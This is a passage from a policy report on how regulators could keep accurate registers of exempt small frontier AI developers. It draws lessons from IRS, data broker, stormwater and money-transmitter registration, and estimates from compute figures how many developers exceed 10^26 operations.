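Organisations with someone to remind them to file did much better at keeping their exemption. About 17% of Indiana's fraternal lodges had been at risk of losing it, but only 5% did. Grønbjerg and colleagues credit national headquarters with helping their local branches to file. Among organisations that had never filed financial information with the IRS, 14% lost their exemption. The figure was 1% or less for those with revenue of $25,000 or more, which had long had to file every year. A small AI developer would resemble the organisations that had never filed, since it makes no other regular filing to the state. It also has no national headquarters to remind it, but its cloud supplier could include a reminder with its monthly bill.

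### The cost of waiting three years

According to the IRS, an organisation loses its exemption only on the due date of the third annual return or notice it misses. A club that closes therefore stays exempt on paper for three years if it closes the day after filing, two years if it closes the day before its next notice is due, and about two and a half years on average. With 15 closures a year for every 100 active organisations, yearly filing under this rule produces more outdated entries than filing every four years with removal after one missed deadline.

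| Renewal and removal rule | Average time a closed organisation stays listed | Outdated entries per 100 active organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly, removal after one missed notice | 6 months | 7 or 8 |
| Two-yearly, removal after one missed notice | 1 year | 15 |
| Four-yearly, removal after one missed notice | 2 years | 30 |
| Yearly, removal after three missed notices | 2½ years | 37 or 38 |

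The wait matters most for new organisations, many of which don't last. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an office within the IRS that helps taxpayers, found that about a third of the roughly 15,000 organisations that gained exemption in 2014 through a new short application form later lost it automatically. An organisation that gained exemption that year and never filed afterwards would have kept it until May 2017, so a 2016 count could have included thousands that had never sent a notice.

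A regulator can let parties that miss a filing keep their exemption and still have a current count, if it counts only those that filed in the latest round and reports the rest separately. An organisation that forgot its notice would then keep its exemption for three years, but after the first missed deadline the regulator would start asking whether it still existed. Futures regulators give no such leeway to exempt commodity pool operators, who lose their exemption the first time they fail to reaffirm it.

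Automatic removal also introduces errors. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, TIGTA (2012), found that the IRS had correctly identified 279,500 organisations that had missed three years of filings, but had potentially overlooked more than 15,000 others. If all of those should have been removed, the IRS missed about 5% of the organisations due for removal. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *Overextended IRS Resources and IRS Errors in the Automatic Revocation and Reinstatement* complained that IRS mistakes were burdening organisations. By then the IRS had sent more than 440,000 revocation notices in 18 months.

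The system failed in a different way in 2020, when the IRS moved a filing deadline to 15 July but could not change the date in the program that sends revocation notices. In a statement that McCambridge quoted, the agency admitted that some organisations received notices too early. The IRS kept organisations that had tried to file electronically by the new deadline off its public list of revoked organisations, but had to work through the paper filings separately. An AI regulator with a dozen names on its register could avoid this kind of mistake by having an official check each one before removing it.

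### Hazardous waste and food facilities

The US Environmental Protection Agency chose a much longer interval for small quantity generators, which are businesses such as dry cleaners and vehicle workshops that produce more than 100 but less than 1,000 kilograms of hazardous waste a month. Under the older federal rules, these businesses notified the agency once, when they obtained an identification number. As businesses closed, moved or changed the amount of waste they produced, the agency's records became outdated, which made it harder for federal and state officials to plan inspections.

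A 2016 agency rule requires small quantity generators to notify it again every four years, beginning in September 2021. Large generators already file a report every two years. If 15% of small generators closed or changed category each year, 48% of the entries from one round would be out of date by the next. The list would still be far better than one that was never renewed, and a dry cleaner would have to fill in only one form every four years. Most states run their own hazardous waste programmes and have to adopt the federal rule before it applies there, so it takes effect at different times. A national total can therefore combine recently renewed entries from one state with much older ones from another.

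Businesses that produce no more than 100 kilograms of hazardous waste a month generally don't file a federal notice, though some states ask them to. Renewal doesn't improve the count of these businesses, because they were never on the list, so the agency has to estimate how many there are.

Since 2012, American food facilities have had to renew their registrations in the last three months of each even-numbered year. The Food and Drug Administration treats a registration as expired if the facility doesn't renew it. Because all facilities renew in the same months, the agency's list is up to date at the start of each odd-numbered year and least accurate in the months before the next renewal period.

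### New York's cybersecurity exemption notices

New York's Department of Financial Services, which now runs the state's AI register, has already tried making exempt firms file a fresh notice. In March 2017 it brought in a cybersecurity rule for the banks, insurers and other businesses it licenses. A firm could skip many of the requirements if it had fewer than 10 employees, less than $5 million in yearly revenue or less than $10 million in assets. It had to send the department a notice of exemption within 30 days of determining that it qualified. The rule gave no date for renewing the notice, so many firms could reasonably have thought that one was enough.

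In *DFS Cybersecurity Regulation*, a memorandum dated 21 December, Maria Vullo (2018), superintendent of the New York State Department of Financial Services, told firms that they had to assess their exempt status every year. Any firm that still qualified therefore had to file a new notice for 2019, even if it had filed before, and had to do so before submitting its yearly certificate of compliance, due on 15 February. CIAB (2019), a trade body for insurance brokers, reported that the department emailed firms about the change on 31 December, 46 days before that deadline. In February, a client alert from the law firm Shipman & Goodwin, *NYSDFS Upcoming Deadlines Fast Approaching* (2019), warned that all the exemptions filed in 2017 and 2018 had expired.

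If many small firms missed the message, the number of valid notices would have fallen in 2019 while the number of small firms stayed the same. Vullo reported in the memorandum that the department had received about 1,000 notices of cybersecurity events, but gave no figure for exemption notices, so outsiders could not tell whether their number fell, or by how much.

By 2021 the department had stopped asking for a yearly notice from firms whose exemption was still valid, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. A firm whose status had changed was to amend or end its exemption as soon as possible. The New York Department of Financial Services' *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500*, which revised the rule in 2023, kept the 30-day deadline for the first notice and again set no date for renewal. Big I New York, an association of insurance agents, tells its members in *NY Cyber Reg* that they need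 to file again only if their circumstances have changed. Its *The Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed* mentions members who have filed every year unnecessarily.

The department can manage without renewal because it has other information about these firms. All of them are licensed, so it can compare the notices with its licence records. Most firms with a partial exemption must also state every April whether they complied with the parts of the rule that still apply to them, which shows that they are still in business. The April filing is weaker evidence that a firm still qualifies for its exemption, because an agency that grew from 15 to 25 employees without noticing the limit might keep certifying that it met the lighter requirements.

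DIGIT has no such records for small AI developers. If Wexcombe filed one exemption notice in 2027 and closed in 2028, the office would have no licence to check and no missing certificate as a sign that it had closed.

The cybersecurity notices would also be awkward to count. A licensed employee covered by his employer's security programme is exempt as an individual and has to file his own notice. An insurance agency with 12 such employees could therefore account for 13 notices, or more if it refiled every year without needing to. Since at least 2021, the department has required filers to give an identifying number, usually their licence number, so that it can match notices to the right person or firm.

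Changes to the thresholds also affect the count. The 2023 revision raised the limits, so a firm now qualifies if it has fewer than 20 employees, less than $7.5 million in revenue or less than $15 million in assets. A New York firm with 15 employees, $9 million in revenue and $20 million in assets was too large for the exemption under the old limits but qualifies under the new ones, so the number of notices could rise even if no new firm opened. AI thresholds may change too, since California must review its definitions every year. If a state raised the computing threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations, Wexcombe's model, at 2 × 10^26, would no longer count as a frontier model. But a one-time notice from Wexcombe would stay on file, and the office would have to work out which old entries still belonged there.

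### Renewing an AI exemption notice

New York requires large developers to renew their registrations every two years, but small developers would need to renew yearly because their status can change every January. Suppose Wexcombe files an exemption notice in March 2027, outgrows the revenue limit later that year, and becomes a large developer in January 2028. If exemption notices are due every March, DIGIT should learn of the change within three months, even if Wexcombe forgets to register. If they are due every second March, DIGIT might not learn of it for 15 months, until March 2029. March would be a better deadline than January because a company needs time to close its accounts and add up its affiliates' revenue.

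The renewal form should also ask whether the company still works with frontier models. The legal definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who "has trained" a frontier model. Read literally, it would still cover a company that trained one in 2026, deleted it in 2027 and now sells accounting software, and that company could truthfully renew its notice every year. To know how many companies are building frontier models, the office needs to ask each filer whether it trained, changed or ran one in the past year, and separately count those that did not.

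With so few companies, the office can find out what happened to each one that does not renew. Suppose the register has 12 small developers, and nine renew by the deadline. An official calls the other three and, if nobody answers, contacts their investors and the cloud companies named on their last notices. She learns that one has merged with another company on the register, one has become a large developer, and one is still training models but forgot to file. The correct count is therefore ten small developers. The office would have reported 12 if it had kept every name, or nine if it had removed every company that missed the deadline.

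## How many non-filers turn up when registers are checked against outside lists

An official can call a company that doesn't renew its notice, but to find one that never filed she needs an outside list.

The usual test is to match the names on an outside list with the register and count those missing, though the first count is usually wrong. The SEC's auditors used this test for Form D, and New York's state auditors used a similar one for the city's AI hiring law.

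Suppose DIGIT has exemption notices from eight small frontier developers, and a researcher draws up her own list of 14 from press reports and model cards. Only seven of her names are on the register, which suggests that half the developers have filed. When she looks into the other seven, she finds that three are labs like Tarnbrook, whose training runs stayed below 10^26 operations, so they owe no notice. One filed under its legal name, but the press calls it by its chatbot's name. The remaining three should have filed but didn't. Of the 11 companies on her list that owe a notice, eight have filed, so coverage is 73%.

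Even that figure leaves out labs on neither list. If four small frontier developers have neither filed nor been covered in the press, true coverage is eight out of 15, or 53%.

A register looks less complete than it is when the outside list includes companies that the law doesn't cover, and more complete than it is when the outside list has gaps. Mistakes in matching names can cause either error. A firm that filed under one name may seem to be missing if the outside list uses another. If the researcher treats a parent and its subsidiaries as one firm, one subsidiary's filing can hide another's failure to file.

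### Data brokers in four states

A data broker collects and sells personal information about people with whom it has no direct relationship. Vermont, California, Texas and Oregon require brokers to register, so each state's register can serve as an outside list for the others. In 2025, two advocacy groups, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, compared the registers and sent the results to California's attorney general and its privacy agency in their *Analysis Report of Data Broker Registration Gaps*.

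The groups copied five registers between 4 and 8 April 2025. These included California's current register, which the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) runs, and its old one, which the attorney general had kept. A program matched entries by business name, email address and web domain, and the groups then checked the names of the missing brokers by hand. They found 750 distinct brokers, of which 459 were on California's current register and 291 were not.

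Matching the names took some care. Brightswipe in California's old register is spelled "Brigthswipe" in Vermont's. Altrata appears under BoardEx, Wealth-X, Boardroom Insiders and several other names, but the groups counted it as one missing broker. California requires each parent or subsidiary that meets the definition to register separately, so Altrata might account for several missing registrations.

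Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?* (2025) gives similar figures for the other states, with 309 brokers missing from Vermont's register, 475 from Oregon's and 524 from Texas's. Each figure is 750 minus the number of brokers on that state's register. A broker that registered only once, in Vermont in 2020, and has since closed would therefore count as missing from the other three states' registers.

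The groups said plainly that they had not shown that any of these companies broke the law. There are many lawful reasons for a broker to be on one register and not another:

- California, Texas and Oregon exclude companies covered by the federal laws on credit reporting and on financial privacy, but Vermont doesn't.
- A broker registered in Texas may deal only in Texans' data.
- A company may have stopped being a data broker since it registered.
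- California exempts a broker that has less than $25 million in yearly revenue, handles the data of fewer than 100,000 Californians, and earns less than half its revenue from selling their data. Oregon and Vermont have no such minimum.

California's size exemption applies automatically, without a filing, as does the revenue threshold in the frontier AI laws. A broker with $4 million in revenue can be on Oregon's register and legally missing from California's, and neither register shows why. If California required exempt brokers to file a notice, the groups could have removed them from the list of missing names.

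The groups' list gives the registers on which each of the 291 names appeared, which helps to separate stronger leads from weaker ones.

| Where the missing broker had registered | Brokers |
|---|---|
| California's old register only | 104 |
| Vermont only | 106 |
| California's old register and Vermont | 44 |
| Texas or Oregon, with or without the others | 37 |

The Texas and Oregon registers date only from 2024, so the 37 brokers on them had recently called themselves data brokers. The other 254 names come only from California's old register and from Vermont's, which includes expired registrations. Many of the businesses found only on Vermont's register look like ones that California's credit-reporting exclusion might cover, such as Advantage Credit, Birchwood Credit Services and Careerbuilder Employment Screening.

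California's register covered 61% of the 750 brokers if all 291 should have been on it, or 93% (459 ÷ 496) if only the 37 should have been. The coverage estimate therefore depends heavily on how many absences were lawful. Both percentages leave out brokers that had never registered in any state. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse thinks those brokers should remain a primary target for enforcement, since comparing registers can't find them.

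Some of the 291 may just have registered late. The deadline was 31 January, and the register had grown to 522 by June. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse describes this as growth of nearly 100, but it is only 63 more than the 459 in the letter.

### What California's investigators found

California's enforcement decisions provide a partial check on the list of missing names. CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* lists decisions against ten companies under the Delete Act, the state's data broker law, between late July 2025 and the end of August 2026. Four of the ten were on the list of 291: Cybba, SalesIntel, S&P Global and Datamasters. Two were hard to recognise because S&P Global appeared under the heading R.L. Polk & Co. and Datamasters under the name of its owner, David Rickenbacher.

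Of the four, only S&P Global was among the 37 brokers with a recent registration in Texas or Oregon. Rickenbacher's name came only from California's old register, and the other two came from that register and Vermont's. A regulator that dismissed the older names as out of date would have missed three of the four.

The absence of the other six companies from the list is harder to interpret. Some may never have registered anywhere, and others may have registered late but before April 2025. The list may have been too early to include LocateSmarter, which CalPrivacy (2026) ordered to pay $116,490 for registering late and obstructing people who wanted to opt out. The law firm Orrick (2026) links that company's duty to register to the 2025 calendar year.

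The two cases that CalPrivacy settled on 30 December 2025 involved companies that were missing from the register for different reasons. S&P Global, a large listed company, had meant to register and believed that it had, according to CalPrivacy's *In the Matter of S&P Global Inc* (2025). It learned that nobody had completed the registration only when investigators contacted it, and by then it had been unregistered for most of the year. The fine is fixed at $200 a day, so the company was fined $62,600 for 313 days.

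Datamasters, which resells mailing lists, said it wasn't covered and told investigators that it did no business in California, but its website offered a spreadsheet describing 204,218 available records of Californian students. According to CalPrivacy's *In the Matter of Rickenbacher Data LLC d/b/a Datamasters* (2025), the owner then said the company had filled orders for nationwide lists without removing Californians, but the company withdrew that statement after hiring lawyers. Datamasters paid $45,000 and agreed to stop selling Californians' data. CalPrivacy needed an investigation to establish that the company should have registered, although matching names can identify a company like this in seconds.

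Being on an outside list did not get either company registered quickly. The advocacy groups sent their letter to CalPrivacy's head of enforcement on 24 June 2025. Datamasters remained unregistered until mid-September and S&P Global until 10 December. Neither settlement mentions the letter, so investigators may have found both companies another way.

S&P Global's settlement also requires it to write to the agency before the registration deadline if it stops being a data broker. If every registered broker had to do that, the agency could distinguish companies that had left the business from those that had failed to renew.

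CalPrivacy has continued to fine late registrants. It fined Cybba $52,400 in August 2026 (CalPrivacy 2026) and SalesIntel $36,400 within weeks. By September it reported more than a dozen other actions against unregistered brokers (CalPrivacy 2026). Texas warned six companies in December 2024 to register or face fines of at least $100 a day, according to a news report reposted by Dissent (2024). Four months later the advocacy groups found one of the six, Spectrum Mailing Lists, only on California's old register, so it had either ignored the warning or persuaded Texas that it wasn't covered.

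### Industrial stormwater permits

Rain running off scrapyards and factory sites can carry oil and metals into rivers, so American industrial sites have had to file for stormwater permits since 1992. They usually file under a general permit, which sets standard conditions for a whole class of sites. The regulator does not tell each site that it is covered, so operators must work that out and come forward, much as a frontier developer would have to.

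Duke and Augustenborg (2006), in *Effectiveness of self-identified and self-reported environmental regulations for industry*, studied several states and found "highly incomplete compliance", with results that varied by state. Compliance was still known to be incomplete in 2004, 12 years after the permits took effect. Ignorance of a new rule could plausibly explain missing filings in the first year or two, but it is a much weaker explanation after a decade, unless regulators had done little to tell operators about the rule.

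Stormwater researchers faced the same problem as the data broker groups, because a directory of industrial businesses includes many that don't have to file. In *Widespread Failure to Comply with U.S. Storm Water Regulations for Industry*, Duke and Shaver (1999) evaluated individual facilities that had not filed to estimate how many were really regulated. Augustenborg and Duke (2001) later studied three municipalities in *Effectiveness Assessment of NPDES Regulations for Storm Water Discharges* and estimated what share of industrial facilities had recognised that they had to comply.

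Checking even a sample of the sites that have not filed can change the coverage estimate a lot. Suppose a directory lists 1,000 industrial sites, of which 300 have filed. Coverage looks like 30%. An inspector visits a random 70 of the 700 that have not filed and finds that 28 of them, or 40%, are regulated. That suggests about 280 of the 700 should have filed, so coverage is about 52% (300 ÷ 580). With a sample of 70, the 40% could be off by about 11 or 12 percentage points, which puts coverage somewhere between 45% and 60%, still well above 30%.

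Data broker regulators could do the same with the 291 names. If CalPrivacy wrote to a random 60 of them and required an answer, it would learn roughly how many absences were lawful. Its enforcement cases can't provide that estimate, because investigators choose whom to pursue and the agency usually announces only the companies that broke the rule.

### Money services businesses and their agents

Cheque cashers, money transfer companies and sellers of money orders are money services businesses under American law. They must register with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that combats money laundering, and renew every two years. The rule took effect in September 1999, and existing businesses had until the end of 2001 to register. Treasury OIG's *Bank Secrecy Act*, an audit by the department's inspector general, found that about 16,100 businesses had registered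 by January 2004.

That number isn't comparable with the number of shops offering these services, because agents are exempt from registration. A corner shop that sends money transfers only on behalf of a large company is that company's agent. If a transfer company works through 5,000 shops, the register has one entry where a survey of shops would find 5,000. Someone using the survey as an outside list would conclude that the register covered almost none of them, even though every business had obeyed the rule. The outside list would also need to leave out businesses whose transactions stay under a dollar threshold, since they don't have to register either.

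The exempt agents file nothing, but the company they work for, the principal, must keep a list of them. Unlike an exemption notice, the list doesn't depend on the exempt party knowing about the requirement. A shopkeeper may never have heard of FinCEN, but the transfer company presumably knows where its shops are, because it has to settle accounts with them. Cloud companies' customer records could similarly identify AI developers that never file.

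Officials could also use the principals' lists to find agents that are no longer fully exempt. A shop that sends transfers for a large company must register for cheque cashing if it also cashes cheques on its own account above the threshold. Officials could check which of the listed shops cash cheques.

To count agents, though, FinCEN would have to collect and combine the lists. Suppose three principals list 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 shops, and 1,500 of those shops each work for two of the three. The lists contain 10,000 entries but only 8,500 shops. Agents of an unregistered principal would be missing, because FinCEN would not know to ask for that principal's list. The public register is little help, because FinCEN's *Money Services Business (MSB) Registrant Search* gives the number of a business's branches but does not name its agents. It also shows each entry as the business typed it, so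 anyone matching names would have to correct misspellings, as the data broker groups did.

FinCEN has studied the agent population directly at least once, in a chapter of FinCEN (2012) based on what it called an "Agent Request Initiative". In 2026, more than 20 years after the rule began, FinCEN was still looking for a reliable number. It asked the public whether it had overlooked any data that would help it estimate the number of agents, according to Money Laundering News' *FinCEN Notice and Request for Comment on MSB Registration Form* (2026).

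The lists may also vary in quality. FinCEN accepts that principals may need extra time to audit and verify them, but leaves that time out of its paperwork estimate. Principals also don't have to report ordinary growth promptly. According to PolicyRisk's *FinCEN Renews Money Biz Registration*, a business must register again within 180 days if its number of agents grows by 50% or more, so a network could grow from 1,000 shops to 1,400 without having to register again before its next renewal.

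Finding unregistered principals requires another outside source. Banks are the obvious one, because a business that handles a lot of cash usually needs an account, and banks must report suspicious activity to the government. According to an official statement on BankersOnline, officials had begun studying those reports to learn how and to what extent banks identify money services businesses that may not have registered. FinCEN's 2012 publication included an analysis of the previous year's reports on such businesses. A bank's suspicion does not prove that a customer should have registered, since the customer may be an exempt agent.

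Some businesses have stayed off the register despite the risk of civil penalties and criminal prosecution. FinCEN said in *Enforcement Actions for Failure to Register as a Money Services Business* (2016) that years of outreach had increased registrations but that some businesses continued to flout the law. Treasury OIG also concluded in *FinCEN Continues to Face Challenges with Money Services Businesses* (2015) that the registration programme still had problems.

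### Which differences affect coverage

The three groups differ in ways that might affect how many of their members file.

| | Data brokers in California | Industrial sites | Money services businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of filer | From an owner-run list seller to S&P Global | Varies by site | From single shops to large transfer companies |
| How officials can find non-filers | Other states' registers, brokers' own advertising | Business directories, site visits | Banks' reports, principals' agent lists |
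| Penalty for not filing | $200 a day | Daily civil penalties under the Clean Water Act | Civil penalties, possible prosecution |
| Are filings public? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not the agent lists |
| Evidence on coverage | 459 registered, up to 291 others missing | "Highly incomplete" compliance, varying by state | Registrations rose, but some businesses still do not register |

Heavier penalties have not clearly produced more complete registers. Money services businesses face the harshest penalty, and some still don't register. But legislators may threaten prosecution where they expect businesses to hide, so the comparison doesn't show that penalties are useless. There is also no coverage rate for money services businesses that can be compared with California's range of 61% to 93% for brokers.

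Being easy to find doesn't seem to be enough to ensure that a company files. Factories are hard to hide, yet many industrial sites went without permits for years. S&P Global was missing from California's register while it was on two other states' registers. Visibility presumably helps only when an official compares the lists and contacts the missing companies.

The variation between states in Duke and Augustenborg's study suggests the same thing. One federal programme applied across the country, so differences in how states publicised and enforced it are a plausible cause. But states also have different industries, and a state with many large chemical plants might have had better coverage than one with many small scrapyards, whatever its officials did.

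California's register had 459 data brokers in April 2025 and 522 that June, and more than 575 had signed up to the state's new data deletion platform by late February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Agency Sees Surge in Data Broker Sign-Ups* (2026). The fine was $200 a day throughout, so a higher fine can't explain the increase. But the advocacy groups publicised the missing names in summer 2025, CalPrivacy set up a team to pursue unregistered brokers that November, and the deletion platform opened in January 2026. Some brokers were also late, and the industry may have grown. These figures can't show how much each factor contributed.

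The effect of company size is equally uncertain. S&P Global failed to complete a registration even though it has a global head of data privacy compliance. Datamasters, whose owner dealt with investigators himself before he hired lawyers, was also missing from the register. But an agency chose to pursue these cases, so they do not show whether large companies file more often than small ones.

All three duties also demand more than an AI exemption notice would. A Californian data broker will pay $9,500 to register for 2027, according to National Law Review's *CALPRIVACY REMINDER*, and must process deletion requests. An industrial site with a permit must monitor its runoff, and a registered money services business must follow anti-money-laundering rules. Wexcombe would send a short form confirming it is exempt from the heaviest duties. If only the burden mattered, exempt AI developers should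 file at a higher rate than businesses under the other three duties.

Matching would also work better for AI developers if California, New York and Illinois all required exemption notices, because the three laws define a frontier developer in nearly the same words. To explain why it filed in California but not in New York, a lab would mostly have to show that it was an exempt university or had no connection with New York, and DIGIT could settle that with a letter. The lab could not cite a different revenue limit or an exclusion for credit agencies.

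## Estimating the number of frontier developers

Matching the register against an outside list finds only the developers on that list. To judge how many are still missing, DIGIT would need to estimate how many frontier developers exist. Public evidence gives a reasonably good count of developers above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, but a poor count of those above the American states' threshold of 10^26.

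### Developers known from public evidence

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps a public list of models that it estimates used at least 10^25 operations. In mid-2025 the list had 33 models from 12 developers: Anthropic, Aramco, ByteDance, Google, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, Mistral, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu. OpenAI had eight of the models, Google six and Anthropic five. A later Epoch AI table, which includes models released in 2026, adds a thirteenth developer, Alibaba. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max used 1.5 × 10^25 operations.

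Very few of these models have a published estimate above 10^26. The clearest cases are xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 has an estimate of 1.5 × 10^26, but the true figure could easily be as low as 5 × 10^25. These estimates give one fairly certain frontier developer, xAI, and one possible one, Anthropic.

That count is almost certainly too low. Epoch AI gives no computing figure for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Meta's Muse Spark, all released in 2026. In September 2026 it still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, although it finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. Developers have probably trained larger models since Grok 4 without publishing enough detail for outsiders to estimate their size. One commenter in the online discussion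 *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* guesses that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 used 10 to 25 times as much computing power as GPT-4. Since GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, that would put both well above 10^26.

Hardware is a better guide to the number of frontier developers. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), the developers with the most computing capacity in 2025 and 2026 were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). All five have very likely reached 10^26, so five is a reasonable guess at the minimum.

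All five earn more than $500 million a year or belong to groups that do. Of the 13 developers above 10^25, only Inflection, Mistral and Zhipu are independent start-ups whose revenue might plausibly be below $500 million, and none of the three has a published estimate above 10^26. These estimates therefore reveal no small frontier developers. If there really are none, an empty exemption register would be accurate, but the register would also be empty if there were six companies like Wexcombe and none of them filed.

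### How reliable the estimates are

Almost every figure on the mid-2025 list is an outsider's estimate. Only the entry for Inflection-2 describes its figure as directly reported by the developer. Epoch AI rates nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. The better estimates usually come from a model's size and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran.

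Where a developer reveals none of this, the institute may estimate the computing power used to train a language model from its benchmark scores. It plots scores against computing power for models where both are known, then reads off the amount that matches the new model's score. To test the method, it left out known models one at a time and estimated each from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put it above the EU threshold.

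Epoch AI's newer labels allow for even larger errors. A "likely" figure should be within a factor of 10 of the truth, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 30. GPT-5's figure of 6.6 × 10^25 is speculative, so the true value could be anywhere from about 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^27, which leaves it unclear whether GPT-5 is a frontier model under the American laws.

Rounding can also decide whether a company counts. Inflection-2 is listed at exactly 1.0 × 10^25. The company said its successor, Inflection-2.5, used 40% of GPT-4's computing power, which works out to 8.4 × 10^24. Epoch AI raised that to 1.0 × 10^25 because the model performed better than Inflection-2. Inflection's place among the 12 developers depends on these two estimates, which may both be slightly too high.

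Another 22 models probably used fewer than 10^25 operations, but the institute could not confidently rule them out. Some, such as the video model Kling, come from companies outside the 12, so the count of developers could rise without anyone training a new model.

### Forecasts to 2028

A regulator planning its staff also needs to know how fast the number of developers will grow. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models would exceed various thresholds by the end of each year to 2028. They assumed that the computing power used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, with 40% of it going to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% afterwards. They divided this training share among models of different sizes in roughly the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when most training compute went to models within a factor of ten of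 the largest. They then ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions.

| By the end of | Models above 10^25, median (90% range) | Models above 10^26, median (90% range) | Models above 10^27, median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

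The forecast for 10^25 has held up reasonably well. The list already had 33 models by mid-2025, and the forecast range for the end of that year began at 32. For 10^26, Grok-3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 would just reach the bottom of the 2025 range. The 2026 forecast is much harder to check because that year's leading models have no public computing figures. If the list has only three models, developers may have trained far fewer large models than expected, or they may have trained two dozen without disclosing their size.

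When Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020–2023, every actual count fell within the predicted range. But they had built the model with data from those same years, so this was an easier test than predicting the future. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. It used the same database of notable models, so its similar result is only weak confirmation.

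Both forecasts are for the number of models, not developers. The mid-2025 list had 2.75 models per developer. At that ratio, the 24 models forecast for the end of 2026 would come from about nine developers, and the 81 forecast for 2028 from about 29. The ratio will probably rise because established labs keep releasing models. For example, four labs that each release three frontier models a year would produce 36 in three years, even if no new developers appeared.

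One of Kumar and Manning's assumptions bears more directly on how many companies can compete at the very top. They assumed that the year's largest training run would take between 5% and 50% of all the computing power used to train released models. At most two developers could carry out a run that large if the share were 50%, and at most 20 could if it were 5%. The middle of their assumed distribution is about 16%, which leaves room for six. More developers could train smaller models that still exceed 10^26.

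Both forecasts leave out models that nobody releases or announces. A regulator that wanted to know about Wexcombe during its year of in-house use would need lists that include unreleased models.

### Where a regulator could find other names

A regulator could compile a list of developers without relying on the register, using records of who has obtained computing power, published models, company accounts, filings with other governments, or complaints from employees.

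| Outside list | Frontier developers it misses | Whether a state regulator can get it now |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and data-centre customers | Those that own their chips, use foreign suppliers or split a run between suppliers | The three state laws put their duties on developers, so it would need the suppliers' cooperation or a new power |
| Chip sales | Those that rent | Public estimates only |
| Published models | Those that use their models in-house or reveal nothing about training | Yes, from websites and public databases |
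| Company accounts | Most private companies | Yes, for listed companies |
| Filings in other jurisdictions | Those with no connection to the jurisdiction | Published lists only, unless the other regulator shares more |
| Whistleblowers | Those whose staff have no concerns or do not speak up | Yes, in California and Illinois, but only when someone comes forward |

Cloud customer records are the most promising way to find small developers, because a start-up with $60 million in revenue is more likely to rent 25,000 chips than to buy them. Epoch AI reports that even large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their computing power from cloud companies, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. It also reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A regulator could therefore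 cover much of the market by approaching a handful of companies.

Suppose Wexcombe carries out 8 × 10^25 operations with one supplier, 7 × 10^25 with another and 5 × 10^25 with a third. If DIGIT asks suppliers only for customers above 10^26, none of the three will name Wexcombe, even though its total is 2 × 10^26. The office would have to ask for every customer above perhaps 10^25 and add up the figures for each corporate group.

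That longer list would include many companies that are not frontier developers. A supplier knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but may not know whether the customer used them to train a model or to run one for users. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier developers. An official would have to ask the customers whether they had trained a frontier model.

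Chip sales show who owns chips rather than who uses them, so the chips Wexcombe rents would appear under its cloud provider's name. Some buyers also resell chips. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power individual developers use, but its figures initially cover only the five largest American developers, all of which are too big for the exemption. It also notes that developers rarely disclose exactly which chips they have.

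Public model databases are the easiest lists to obtain. Epoch AI built its list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by reviewing every recent release from seven companies known to have enough hardware. It also looked for other developers on benchmark leaderboards and among the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Epoch AI says it now runs an automated search for new models every week. These methods work well for labs that publicize their models, but not for those that keep them in-house.

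The databases also leave out most companies that modify somebody else's model. Epoch AI does not count fine-tuned versions of the same model separately, and Kumar and Manning warn that the number of regulated models could be higher than their forecast if laws cover such changes. This may matter little at 10^26 for now, because many leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and change, seem to be well below that level. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5 are both estimated to be below 10^25. If a developer released the weights of a model above 10^26, hundreds of companies might fine-tune it, and the count would then depend heavily on whether those companies are frontier developers, which is unsettled.

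Company accounts are more useful for applying the revenue test than for identifying frontier developers, because they seldom include the number of operations used in a training run.

American states would have a much better list if they could see the EU's notices, because even Tarnbrook would have to file a notice if it planned to offer its model in Europe. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. An American official could also compare her register with the list of models the Commission must publish, though that list may omit some.

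A whistleblower can reveal a lab that appears on no other list. But according to National Law Review, California's attorney general will publish only anonymous annual summaries of whistleblower reports, so DIGIT could learn from a summary that someone had complained about a small developer, but not which developer it was.

### Capture–recapture

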